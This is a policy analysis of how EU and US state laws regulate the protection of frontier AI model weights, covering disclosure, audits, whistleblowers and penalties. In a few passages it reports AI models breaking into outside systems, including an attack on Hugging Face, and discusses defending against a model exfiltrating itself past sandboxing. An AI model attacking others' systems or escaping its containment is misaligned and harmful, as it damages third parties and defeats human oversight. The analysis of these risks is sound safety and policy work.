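Coglianese and Lazer classify disclosure by its purpose. If legislators want to inform the public, disclosure is the goal itself. If they want managers to think harder about the harm their company could do, it is an elementary form of management-based regulation. According to *From Principles to Rules*, some scholars treat "outcome-based" and "management-based" as near-synonyms because both leave the method to the company. The difference matters for weights because a company that wrote and followed a sensible plan, but still couldn't keep out the ten hackers, has met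 a management-based duty and failed an outcome-based one.

All of the laws mix these kinds of duty:

| Instrument | Prescriptive | Outcome-based | Management-based | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None for weights | "Adequate" protection | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Serious incidents, to officials |
| The Code | 25 controls, each replaceable | Defences must meet the Security Goal and leave an acceptable risk | Write a framework and follow it | Mostly to the AI Office |
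| California SB 53 | None for weights | None | Write a framework and follow it | Framework to the public; some incidents to officials |
| New York RAISE Act | None for weights | None | Same as California | Same, but the framework must be "in detail" |
| Illinois act | None for weights | None | Same as California, plus audits | Same as California |

SB 53's duty to follow the framework is management-based, although people often call the statute a transparency law. Without that duty, a company could publish an honest plan and ignore it.

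### Which kind suits weight security

Coglianese and Lazer argue that outcome-based rules work when a regulator can measure results cheaply, and that prescriptive rules work when companies operate in similar ways and use stable technology. When neither condition holds, they see a strong case for management-based rules.

A regulator can't easily measure the results of weight security. Suppose a company with weak defences has a 5% chance each year of having its weights stolen, and a company with strong defences has a 1% chance. The weakly defended company still has an 86% chance of avoiding theft for three years, against 97% for the other, so a regulator can infer very little from a clean record. A skilled thief may also leave no trace. An outcome-based rule would therefore have to rely on a substitute measure, such as the results of a mock attack.

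It is harder to say whether developers are similar enough for prescriptive rules. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is too varied for fixed rules. Its examples are self-driving cars, social media and software that classifies images or job applicants, each of which can cause harm in different ways. This is a good argument about the uses of AI, but much of it doesn't apply to weights. However customers use a model, its weights are a large file on a server, and the few companies with frontier models keep their weights on similar hardware and face many of the same thieves. Coglianese and Crum also accept that specific rules can accompany management-based ones where the best practice is obvious.

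Some of the technology for securing weights is stable, and some is changing quickly. Companies have known for decades how to encrypt a file, limit who can open it and keep a list of copies. They have much less experience of running a huge model inside protected hardware or protecting weights from the model itself. This suggests that laws should prescribe the basics and leave the newer defences to each company's plan. It is therefore easier to defend the state laws' lack of a long list of controls than their lack of any minimum.

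### The case for disclosure

#### Attacks change faster than rules

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Scholars call this difficulty the "pacing problem", a term Winter and Bullock use in *Radical Optionality*. Recent events support Bailey's view. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. A list of controls written in 2023 would probably have done little to address either.

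A company can respond to a new attack within days and publish the change to its framework afterwards. The framework must include criteria for when to update it (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025).

Some security controls go out of date much more slowly than others. The 802.1x standard in the Code dates from 2001, as does AES, the most common form of 256-bit encryption. A 2001 rule requiring companies to encrypt their most valuable files and keep track of every copy would still be sound today.

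Disclosure laws can also fall behind. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, thinks that was a mistake. The law let companies choose their own defences but fixed the definition of a reportable incident in statute.

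The pacing problem is therefore a better argument for letting a regulator revise detailed requirements than for leaving them out. In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the difficulty of updating federal law one of its main objections to using SB 53 as a federal standard. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a definition fairly easily, but Congress can take years to change a law even when everyone agrees it should. ARI wants a federal agency to have the power to adjust which companies, incidents and parts of a framework the law covers.

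#### Developers know more than regulators

A developer knows where its weights are, which experiments need direct access to them and which controls its researchers would work around. An official writing rules for the whole industry knows little about these things. Coglianese and Lazer add that employees may find their own company's rules more reasonable than the government's and therefore follow them more willingly.

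But a company that knows how to reduce a risk may not want to pay for it, and Coglianese and Lazer stress that companies also have little reason to reveal what they know. Developers also don't know more than the government about everything. An intelligence agency probably knows more than any AI company about which foreign services are trying to steal models and how.

Officials still need expertise when companies write their own plans. American meat and poultry plants write their own food-safety plans under the HACCP system, and the government has inspectors in every plant. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 federal audit which found that these inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans. California avoids this problem because no official approves the security section, but the state then makes no use of the developer's superior knowledge, which helps the public only if the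 developer chooses to act on it.

#### Published promises create pressure and evidence

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the bill's public disclosure rules as building on that approach.

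The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others explains the reasoning as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind them, so that later laws can be better. Since the report was written, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

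Disclosure also stops careless companies from gaining an advantage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do, which makes competition fairer. A company that really limits access to its weights no longer has to compete with one that can falsely claim to do so without consequence.

The argument about evidence is convincing for dangerous capabilities but much less so for weight security. A framework describes what a company intends to do, and the company may redact the most informative parts. The state usually learns of a theft only after someone has been hurt. After five years of SB 53, legislators could still know almost nothing about which controls prevent theft, even if they had learned a great deal about which models can help build weapons. The Carnegie report recognises part of this problem, since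 it urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The case for prescription

#### Much of the harm falls on outsiders

Developers bear only part of the harm from a theft, so they may protect their weights too little. Coglianese and Lazer use the same reasoning to decide when requiring a plan is enough. If a company's interests largely match the public's, the government may only need to make the company study the problem, because the company will then carry out its plan for its own benefit.

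The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act makes companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, but it doesn't make them follow the plans or show them to the public. In a 1997 survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The facilities reported on themselves and a single project was enough to count, so the figure is less impressive than it looks, but it still suggests that planning can change what companies do.

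Weight security is a much harder case. A factory that uses less solvent also buys less, so its plan may pay for itself. Isolating weights brings no such automatic saving, so a developer has little commercial reason to carry out the parts of its plan that mainly protect outsiders.

#### Nobody can judge security from a public summary

Two companies could both publish the sentence "Only staff who need the weights can access them" even if 12 people have access at one and 1,200 at the other. If a regulator made them publish those numbers, it would help readers compare the companies, but readers still couldn't check whether the numbers were true.

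The California working group wrote, in a passage that ARI quotes, that transparency alone is "insufficient", because tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI argues that without systematic checks, the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and would catch only fairly egregious violations.

This is an argument for inspecting companies, whether or not there is a list of controls. A list does make an inspector's job easier, and *From Principles to Rules* makes the same point about specific rules in general. An inspector can check whether every copy of the weights appears in a registry, but deciding whether a company's whole approach to insider threats is sound takes expert judgment, and experts might disagree.

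#### A duty to keep promises rewards modest ones

ARI complains that SB 53 would let a large company write, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. That is a slight overstatement, though a token precaution might be enough to comply. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its policy.

Coglianese and Lazer show with a simple calculation why a rule that only enforces companies' own plans can backfire. Say a company thinks that studying a problem has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to it. The study has an expected value of $100,000, so the company will carry it out if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study reveals something that would help only the public, and that the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected value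 becomes:

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The company is now better off not studying the problem, even if the study is free. If it does study the problem, it has a reason to hide findings that would cost it money.

The state laws require a large developer to write a framework, but they don't specify how thoroughly it must investigate first. A security team might suspect that 200 engineers can copy the weights and want to cut that number to 20. If it writes the target into the framework now, the company will be in breach until it meets the target. The company's lawyers will probably suggest saying only that access is "limited".

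Coglianese and Lazer propose making companies' planning open enough for a regulator to evaluate, with technically competent officials, penalties for false data and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and bans false statements, but no official routinely examines the planning behind a company's plan. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" should make it harder for a company to leave out the number of engineers, though it doesn't affect how hard the company looks for problems.

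Companies have some reasons to promise more than the minimum. They want to recruit people who care about safety, and a framework that suddenly became vaguer would attract attention. A legal minimum matters most for companies that don't feel these pressures, because it limits how little they can promise.

### How far apart the three positions are

Bailey calls transparency a starting point, Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers call SB 53 a "critical first step", and ARI calls it a good first step that would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. All three treat published frameworks as a beginning, and they disagree mainly about how much more the government should already be able to do.

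ARI's proposal would build on disclosure. Agencies would study the commitments that companies publish, identify the best practices among them and turn some into minimum standards. For weights, this could work well at the lower security levels, where experts largely agree. It could also weaken the commitments, because companies that expect them to become legal duties for everyone have another reason to keep them modest. Agencies would do better to draw on confidential inspections and security research as well.

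ARI offered the RAISE Act as a better model when the act still required "reasonable" protections. New York removed that requirement four months later, so the comparison no longer holds.

ARI also wants officials to have emergency powers. If they learned that a foreign agency was about to steal a particular model, SB 53 would give them no authority to order extra protection. Neither better frameworks nor a fixed list of controls would give them that authority.

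### Whether publishing defences helps attackers

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883, and cryptographers have argued since, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This principle is a good test of an encryption method but is less helpful for a whole company, whose defences include tired guards, old software and employees with debts. A thief who knew which of these was weakest could save months of work.

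How much a disclosure helps a thief depends on what it reveals. These statements are invented:

| Statement | Value to the public | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| "We encrypt all stored weights" | Some | Almost none |
| "Our defences should stop criminals but not intelligence agencies" | High | Low |
| "Forty people can copy the weights" | High | Some |
| The names of those forty people | Almost none | High |
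| "Our newest data centre has no alarm for large transfers" | High | High |

Only the last statement presents a real dilemma. Knowing how many people have access might help a thief a little, but a capable thief would already expect dozens at a large laboratory. The security risk is therefore a good reason to redact particular facts, but not to write a vague framework.

Regulators should know about weaknesses like the missing alarm, but the public should not. The Code handles this better than the state laws do, because signatories send the details to the AI Office. But outsiders see very little. CSET points out that signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if a model could pose more risk than others on the European market, and then only as far as necessary. It regrets the loss of public scrutiny. That loss matters more for tests of dangerous capabilities,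 which outside scientists could usefully criticise, than for weaknesses in a company's network.

The need to keep security arrangements secret can be a reason to prescribe controls rather than require disclosure. A company that says it meets a public standard reveals little beyond the standard itself. If it must explain its own arrangements instead, it has to decide how much to reveal, and spies could steal even the details it gives only to a regulator.

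### Whether named controls become a checklist

*From Principles to Rules* warns that companies may follow specific rules without considering their purpose, or look for ways around them. Its example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits during official tests and exceeded them on the road.

A sensible security control may not reduce losses. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no evidence that American hospitals using encryption had fewer publicised losses of patient data. Losses through internal fraud and missing equipment were more common at these hospitals. Encryption doesn't stop an employee who has permission to read the files, and it may make people less careful with their laptops. The study can't prove that encryption caused the losses, because hospitals with worse problems may have been more likely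 to buy it. It is still a warning for weight-security rules, since an insider at an AI developer may also have the keys.

Compulsion may also make a control less effective. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2014) studied 2,386 American healthcare organisations and found that those that invested in security before suffering a breach had fewer failures afterwards. The benefit was smaller when the investment came in response to outside pressure, perhaps because managers who buy a tool to satisfy an inspector take less care in using it. Mandates could still be useful, since an organisation that would otherwise have bought nothing may gain even from a tool it uses with little care.

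The Code guards somewhat against box-ticking, since a signatory could implement all 25 controls and still miss its Security Goal. Whether this works depends on the AI Office. A small team with many Model Reports to read will find it much easier to count controls than to judge whether they would stop ten professional hackers.

Vague promises can become a formality just as easily as a checklist can. A company can copy the same paragraph about "industry-leading measures" into its framework every year, whereas a checklist would at least require it to encrypt the weights.

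### How well the European list has aged

The Code's list was 17 months old in December 2026, and AI had changed very rapidly in that time. If prescriptive rules become outdated as quickly as their critics fear, the list should already look dated.

Most of the security controls in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have not become outdated. Encryption, multi-factor authentication, background checks and a registry of copies of the model weights are about as useful as they were when the Code was published in July 2025. A signatory can also replace a control that becomes obsolete without waiting for a new version of the Code.

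The list's vague adjectives have turned out to be useful. For example, it calls for "regular" software updates. Now that models can find and exploit unknown flaws, a company that updates monthly may be exposed for weeks. The AI Office could reasonably expect more frequent updates under the current wording, whereas a rule that said "every 30 days" would have needed an amendment.

The list seems most outdated on AI models as attackers. Its main safeguard against a model exfiltrating itself is sandboxing. That was a reasonable start in 2025, but after OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems, a developer would be rash to depend so heavily on one kind of barrier. The Code's description of the outside attacker is also dated, because AI now lets a small group do more.

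So far, the list has become outdated mostly because of what it omits. Adding items would fix this, and companies would have little reason to complain that the existing items force them to use outdated technology.

### Evidence from other industries

Disclosure has had a measurable but small effect on security outside AI. American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) used these differences in timing and Federal Trade Commission figures on identity theft from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

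Those laws make a company report an actual failure to the people it affects, who can then watch their bank accounts, and this probably helped the laws work. SB 53 mostly makes companies publish their intentions, and its reports of failures go to officials in confidence. The study is therefore better evidence for requiring early reports of thefts than for requiring published frameworks.

Coglianese and Crum cite two encouraging studies of management-based rules. Lori Bennear (2007) used data on about 31,000 American manufacturing plants and found that toxic releases fell more in states that required pollution-prevention planning. Minor and Parrett (2017) found that foodborne illness decreased after HACCP planning became compulsory. Coglianese and Nash are more cautious in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluding that such strategies deserve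 more attention but are unlikely to produce results significant or reliable enough to make them society's main approach to protecting the environment.

The food rules are also much stricter than the state AI laws. A meat plant must identify every point where it could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, and keep records that inspectors can read. The US Department of Agriculture added outcome-based limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* because it didn't want to rely on plans alone. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* limit exceeded the department's legal authority. New York's new AI office could face a similar challenge if it tried to require a particular level of security.

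Food inspectors can also test meat for bacteria to measure directly whether a plan is working. No laboratory test shows whether a thief has copied a model, so industries that defend against deliberate attack are a closer comparison.

US nuclear power plants have an outcome-based security rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attackers that each plant must be able to defeat and keeps the details secret. The operator designs its own defences, and the Commission tests them with mock attacks at least every three years. The Code's minimum Security Goal similarly defines an attacker to defend against, but that definition is public, and the Code's rules on mock attacks are far looser.

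A federal law on chemical plant security combined management-based and outcome-based duties until Congress let it lapse in 2023. High-risk plants wrote their own security plans, and federal officials approved or rejected them using performance standards that were stricter for riskier plants. The officials could not reject a plan merely because it lacked a particular control. An AI law could take the same approach to model weights. The developer would choose its defences, as in California, but would have to convince an expert that they were good enough.

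## How compliance can be checked

Anyone can visit the website of a large developer in California to check whether it has published a security policy. To find out whether staff follow the policy, someone has to see internal records such as access logs. Experts have to judge whether the defences would stop the attackers they are aimed at, such as a team of ten professional hackers, ideally after a mock attack.

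| Means of checking | Does a policy exist? | Do staff follow it? | Would it stop the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework published under state law | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Model Report under the Code | Yes | Only by the developer's account | Only by the developer's account |
| European Commission's request for records | Yes | Yes, if the records are complete | Partly |
| Evaluation by the EU AI Office | Yes | Partly | Potentially |
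| Developer's own mock attacks | No | Partly | Partly |
| Illinois audit | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Whistleblower | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### What the AI Office receives

A signatory to the Code gives the AI Office its full framework, and then a Model Report for each model it puts on the market. Under Measure 7.3 (Samwald et al.), the report must state the Security Goal, describe all security mitigations, explain how they meet the goal, and justify any substitute for a listed control. The signatory may redact the report only if national security law requires it.

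But the company writes the report itself, and a mistaken security team will produce a mistaken report in good faith.

If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may also send the report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version in the meantime. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable but needn't list the security mitigations, so officials may not see that list until three weeks after launch. The company must then generally update the report every six months for its most capable models on the market.

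A model that the company uses only in-house needs no Model Report. Officials may still get some warning, because the reports on the company's other models must outline any new protections planned for more advanced models.

In its yearly assessment of the framework, a signatory must record any failures to follow it and the reasons for them. This assessment may be the most useful document for checking whether staff follow the policy. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, but not the assessment, so the office would be wise to ask for it.

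### How developers test themselves

Appendix 4.5 of the Code requires signatories to obtain assurance that their defences meet the Security Goal. They must monitor their networks and devices for intruders, give outsiders a secure way to report flaws, and periodically test the integrity of their staff. To test integrity, an investigator might pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer money for a copy of the weights.

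Red-teaming is the closest thing to a direct test of the Security Goal. If the mock attackers reach the weights, the company has a weakness to fix, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret because real attackers may put in much more work. Five people working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks, while ten criminals working for five months put in more than 200. A company can partly make up for this by giving the red team a head start, such as an employee's password, but it should then report what the team started with. The Code doesn't set the length or difficulty of red-teaming, or expressly require the Model Report to include the results.

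The Code lets a company skip outside security reviews if it considers its own expertise adequate. It is stricter about tests of what a model can do, which generally require independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The difference is hard to justify, since a security team has at least as much reason to overrate its own work as a team that tests models. The drafters may have worried about showing more outsiders how a company protects its weights.

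If an outside review takes place, the signatory must include any available report from it in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. This could give the AI Office a second opinion on whether the defences would work.

### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. The Commission could ask for a year of access reviews, the latest red-team report and a list of everyone who can copy the weights.

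If that information is insufficient to assess compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations.

The better reading of Article 92 is that an "evaluation" of a model can include testing the security around it, because the article covers compliance with all of the provider's obligations under the Act, including the duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A company could still argue that the article covers only the model's behavior and not its protection against theft.

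The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, supports this reading by stating that the access may extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the company's employees have. An expert could log in with an ordinary researcher's permissions, try to copy a large file out of the network, and see whether anyone noticed. This would reveal far more about the company's defences than another written explanation.

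The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes sense for capability tests, because a company that saw the questions could train its model to answer them. But it is risky for weight security, because a thief could use an unlogged route to the weights with less chance of being detected. The Commission should use the power sparingly when an evaluation involves the weights themselves, and could have a trusted third party keep the logs instead.

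Neither article mentions entering a company's premises. To find out whether guards check visitors at a data centre, officials might have to rely on documents or the company's cooperation.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits. Its law requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates also pushed for audits in California and New York, but neither final law requires them.

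The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read files on company premises and restricting notes and copies. "Materials" clearly covers access logs and staff records, but less clearly the servers themselves, so a company could refuse to let the auditor try to break into them.

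Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor's report must contain:

- whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for ensuring compliance
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
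- the people who carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can request access to the report, but the bill still allows redactions in the version they see. The bill exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" officials from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some.

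Under the Illinois bill, the audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations.

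#### A weak policy, perfectly followed

Suppose a company's framework allows any of its 300 researchers to keep unreleased weights on a password-protected laptop, and states that the company checks the passwords every month. The company follows this policy, as well as the parts of its framework that cover the other nine subjects.

The auditor would almost certainly find no failure, because the company has described its practices and followed them. The auditor must follow best practices for auditing, not for protecting weights. The assessment of internal controls doesn't help much either, because it concerns the arrangements that make the company carry out its policy, such as whether someone checks the passwords each month.

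An auditor could criticise the policy in a few ways. If the company has promised in its framework to review every year whether its protections are adequate, but has never reviewed the laptop rule, that is a deviation. If the company tells customers that its security is "state of the art", the auditor could record a misleading statement. The auditor could also comment that laptops are a poor place to store weights, since the bill doesn't forbid extra comments. But the company could still get a clean report if it described its laptop rule honestly, reviewed it every year and decided that it was fine.

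| Company | Likely audit finding | Would it stop ten professional hackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Allows laptops and follows its policy exactly | Substantial compliance | Almost certainly not |
| Keeps weights on isolated servers and follows its policy exactly | Substantial compliance | Perhaps |
| Keeps weights on isolated servers but misses two promised access reviews | Possibly a material deviation | Perhaps |

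The company with the laptops could therefore get a better report than the one with isolated servers and two late reviews. An audit under Illinois SB 315 checks whether a company keeps its promises, but not whether the promises are any good. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the law as a step from transparency to verification. A small amendment would fix much of this by requiring the auditor to state which kinds of attacker the defences would probably stop.

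### What California and New York can find out

California's officials can read the same public documents as everyone else, and they also receive quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, which needn't mention weight security. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers describe SB 53's approach as one that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", and add that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Their description of SB 53 is generous for weights. The act provides for no audits or inspections, so the state depends heavily on someone inside the company speaking up.

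New York's office will receive similar summaries, along with incident reports and ownership statements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. The act has no section on audits or inspections either.

The office could narrow the gap by using its power to add reporting requirements, set out in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026). It could probably require each company to report annually how often it had broken its own security rules and why, since that is plainly a reporting requirement. An order to let the office's own hackers test a company's security would be much harder to justify under the same wording.

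### Whistleblowers

A security engineer may know that staff ignore a written two-person approval rule, or that a manager switched off an alarm because it slowed an experiment. Nobody would learn this from a published framework, and an auditor who visits once a year could miss it.

In Illinois, a protected employee can take such information to the state, federal authorities, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. As in California, the employee must reasonably believe that the information reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any reports that accuse them personally.

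An engineer at the company that keeps weights on laptops has no violation to report, but the danger test could still protect a report. If one of those laptops holds a model that can help make a biological weapon, the danger may be specific and substantial enough to meet the test. The engineer could then raise, as a whistleblower, the question that the Illinois auditor doesn't have to answer.

The main weakness is that few people qualify for whistleblower protection. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments to California's bill narrowed eligibility. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the law protects "employees or contractors", but the law's special protection is for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes a contractor who notices a disconnected alarm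 while maintaining the data centre, and a researcher who works on something else and finds the weights in an open folder. General whistleblower laws may still protect some of these people, and the Illinois act expressly preserves the general laws in that state.

The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against "any person" who gives authorities information acquired through work for the signatory. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects contractors' staff. However, the directive may offer little protection to an engineer in San Francisco, where many of the people with useful evidence work.

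### The practical limits

Few people understand both frontier AI and attacks by professional hackers, and most of these experts work for AI developers or sell services to them. MultiState sees the delay until 2028 as time to build auditing expertise. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies try a practice audit first, which would also give auditors some experience. Demand for auditors may grow further if California passes the proposed Assure Act, which would extend the state's rules to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

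The Illinois qualification rule may not ensure that auditors can assess the security of model weights. It requires an auditor to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the "safety of frontier models". A firm could meet that requirement with specialists in model behaviour who have never examined a data centre's network.

It is also hard for auditors to stay independent in such a small market. An auditor with five clients loses a fifth of its business if one leaves, and the Illinois bill doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a gentler one the next year. The EU's rules for experts protect independence somewhat better, because the Commission chooses the experts and considers their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

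Every inspection also creates a security risk. An auditor who works for several developers could end up with notes on all their weaknesses, and a spy might find it easier to steal from the auditor than from any of the developers. Reading files only on the company's premises reduces this risk but makes the audit slower and less thorough. Suppose ten of the 10,000 entries in an access log show a breach of the rules. An auditor who checks 100 random entries by hand has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten, and would need to check about 2,600 to have a 95% chance. A program could check all 10,000 in seconds, so companies should let auditors run their own software on the premises, even if they can't take the data away.

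No program can find a theft that the log never recorded, such as one where the attacker switched off the logging or copied the weights through a server the company had forgotten. The best response is to test whether the company would notice a theft. An auditor could place a dummy file the size of the real weights on a protected server, try to move it out by several routes, and count how many attempts set off an alarm. Neither the Code nor the Illinois act specifically requires this test, though a signatory to the Code could include it in its red-teaming.

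## Penalties and enforcement so far

In California, a large developer that breaks its own weight-security policy risks a penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois will have the same maximum for a first violation and a maximum of $3 million for each later one. The European Union can fine a provider with inadequate security up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. No regulator appears to have brought a case about weight security yet, although the European Commission has asked developers how they prevent theft.

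### Who can act, and against whom

| Regime | Who acts | Against whom | Maximum | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney General, in court | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Attorney General, in court | Large frontier developers | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Attorney General, in court | Large frontier developers | Same as New York | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit duties 2028) |
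| New York and Illinois registration | The state's AI regulator, after a hearing | Developers that don't register or that file false information | $1,000 a day | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

Section 1427 of the New York State Senate's amended text of the RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $3 million "per subsequent violation". Summaries of the Act disagree about repeat violations, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same figure.

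All three states penalise the same four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, not reporting a critical safety incident, and not following one's own framework. The enrolled act from the Illinois General Assembly adds a fifth, not having the yearly audit, though the penalty summary in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* omits it. No state lists failure to review the framework every year, so a company that skipped the review would risk a penalty only if it had promised the review in its framework, as most companies probably will.

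The Attorneys General can't seek these penalties from smaller developers, although those developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements. However, safety staff protected by the whistleblower chapter of California's law can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation. If an employee shows that their disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

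The state penalties for breaking a framework don't depend on intent or carelessness, though the amount depends on the violation's severity. New York's act lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. That argument could help a company whose stolen model injured people, but it wouldn't excuse the company for ignoring its own access rules.

In Illinois, the Attorney General could try to penalise a company in 2027 for breaking the framework it published for California, because the section refers only to a company's "own frontier AI framework". The better reading is that this penalty is not available until 2028, when the duty to comply begins.

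The registration penalty comes to $365,000 a year, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 19 minutes. The Attorney General could probably also seek the larger penalty, because a registration statement is a document the company must send to the state.

SB 1047 would have expressly let the Attorney General ask a court to order better security, but none of the three acts does. California's Attorney General might get such an order under the state's general law on unfair competition, which covers unlawful business practices. Without such an order, the state acts' penalties would punish a company for storing weights carelessly but would not make it move them.

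### How an EU fine works

The Commission can fine small providers as well as large ones. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to any provider with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €20 million in revenue could in theory be fined three-quarters of that revenue, although the fine must be proportionate.

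The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change these figures, which remain in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August, as Quartz (2026) reported, except for models on the market before August 2025.

Unlike the states, the Commission must find that a provider acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. A provider that took sensible precautions and still lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service should therefore avoid a fine. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers to an information request, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a request to take specific measures. These cases may be easier to prove than inadequate security, because the Commission doesn't have to decide what "adequate" means.

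The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice when it sets a fine. Signing the Code may therefore reduce a fine, but a company that ignored its commitments would have trouble arguing for leniency.

The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 requires the Commission to send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

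The Commission has five years from the day the misconduct ends to impose a fine. If a company protected its weights badly until the end of 2028 and a theft came to light in 2032, the Commission could still fine it in 2033. An information request restarts the five years, usually up to a total of ten years.

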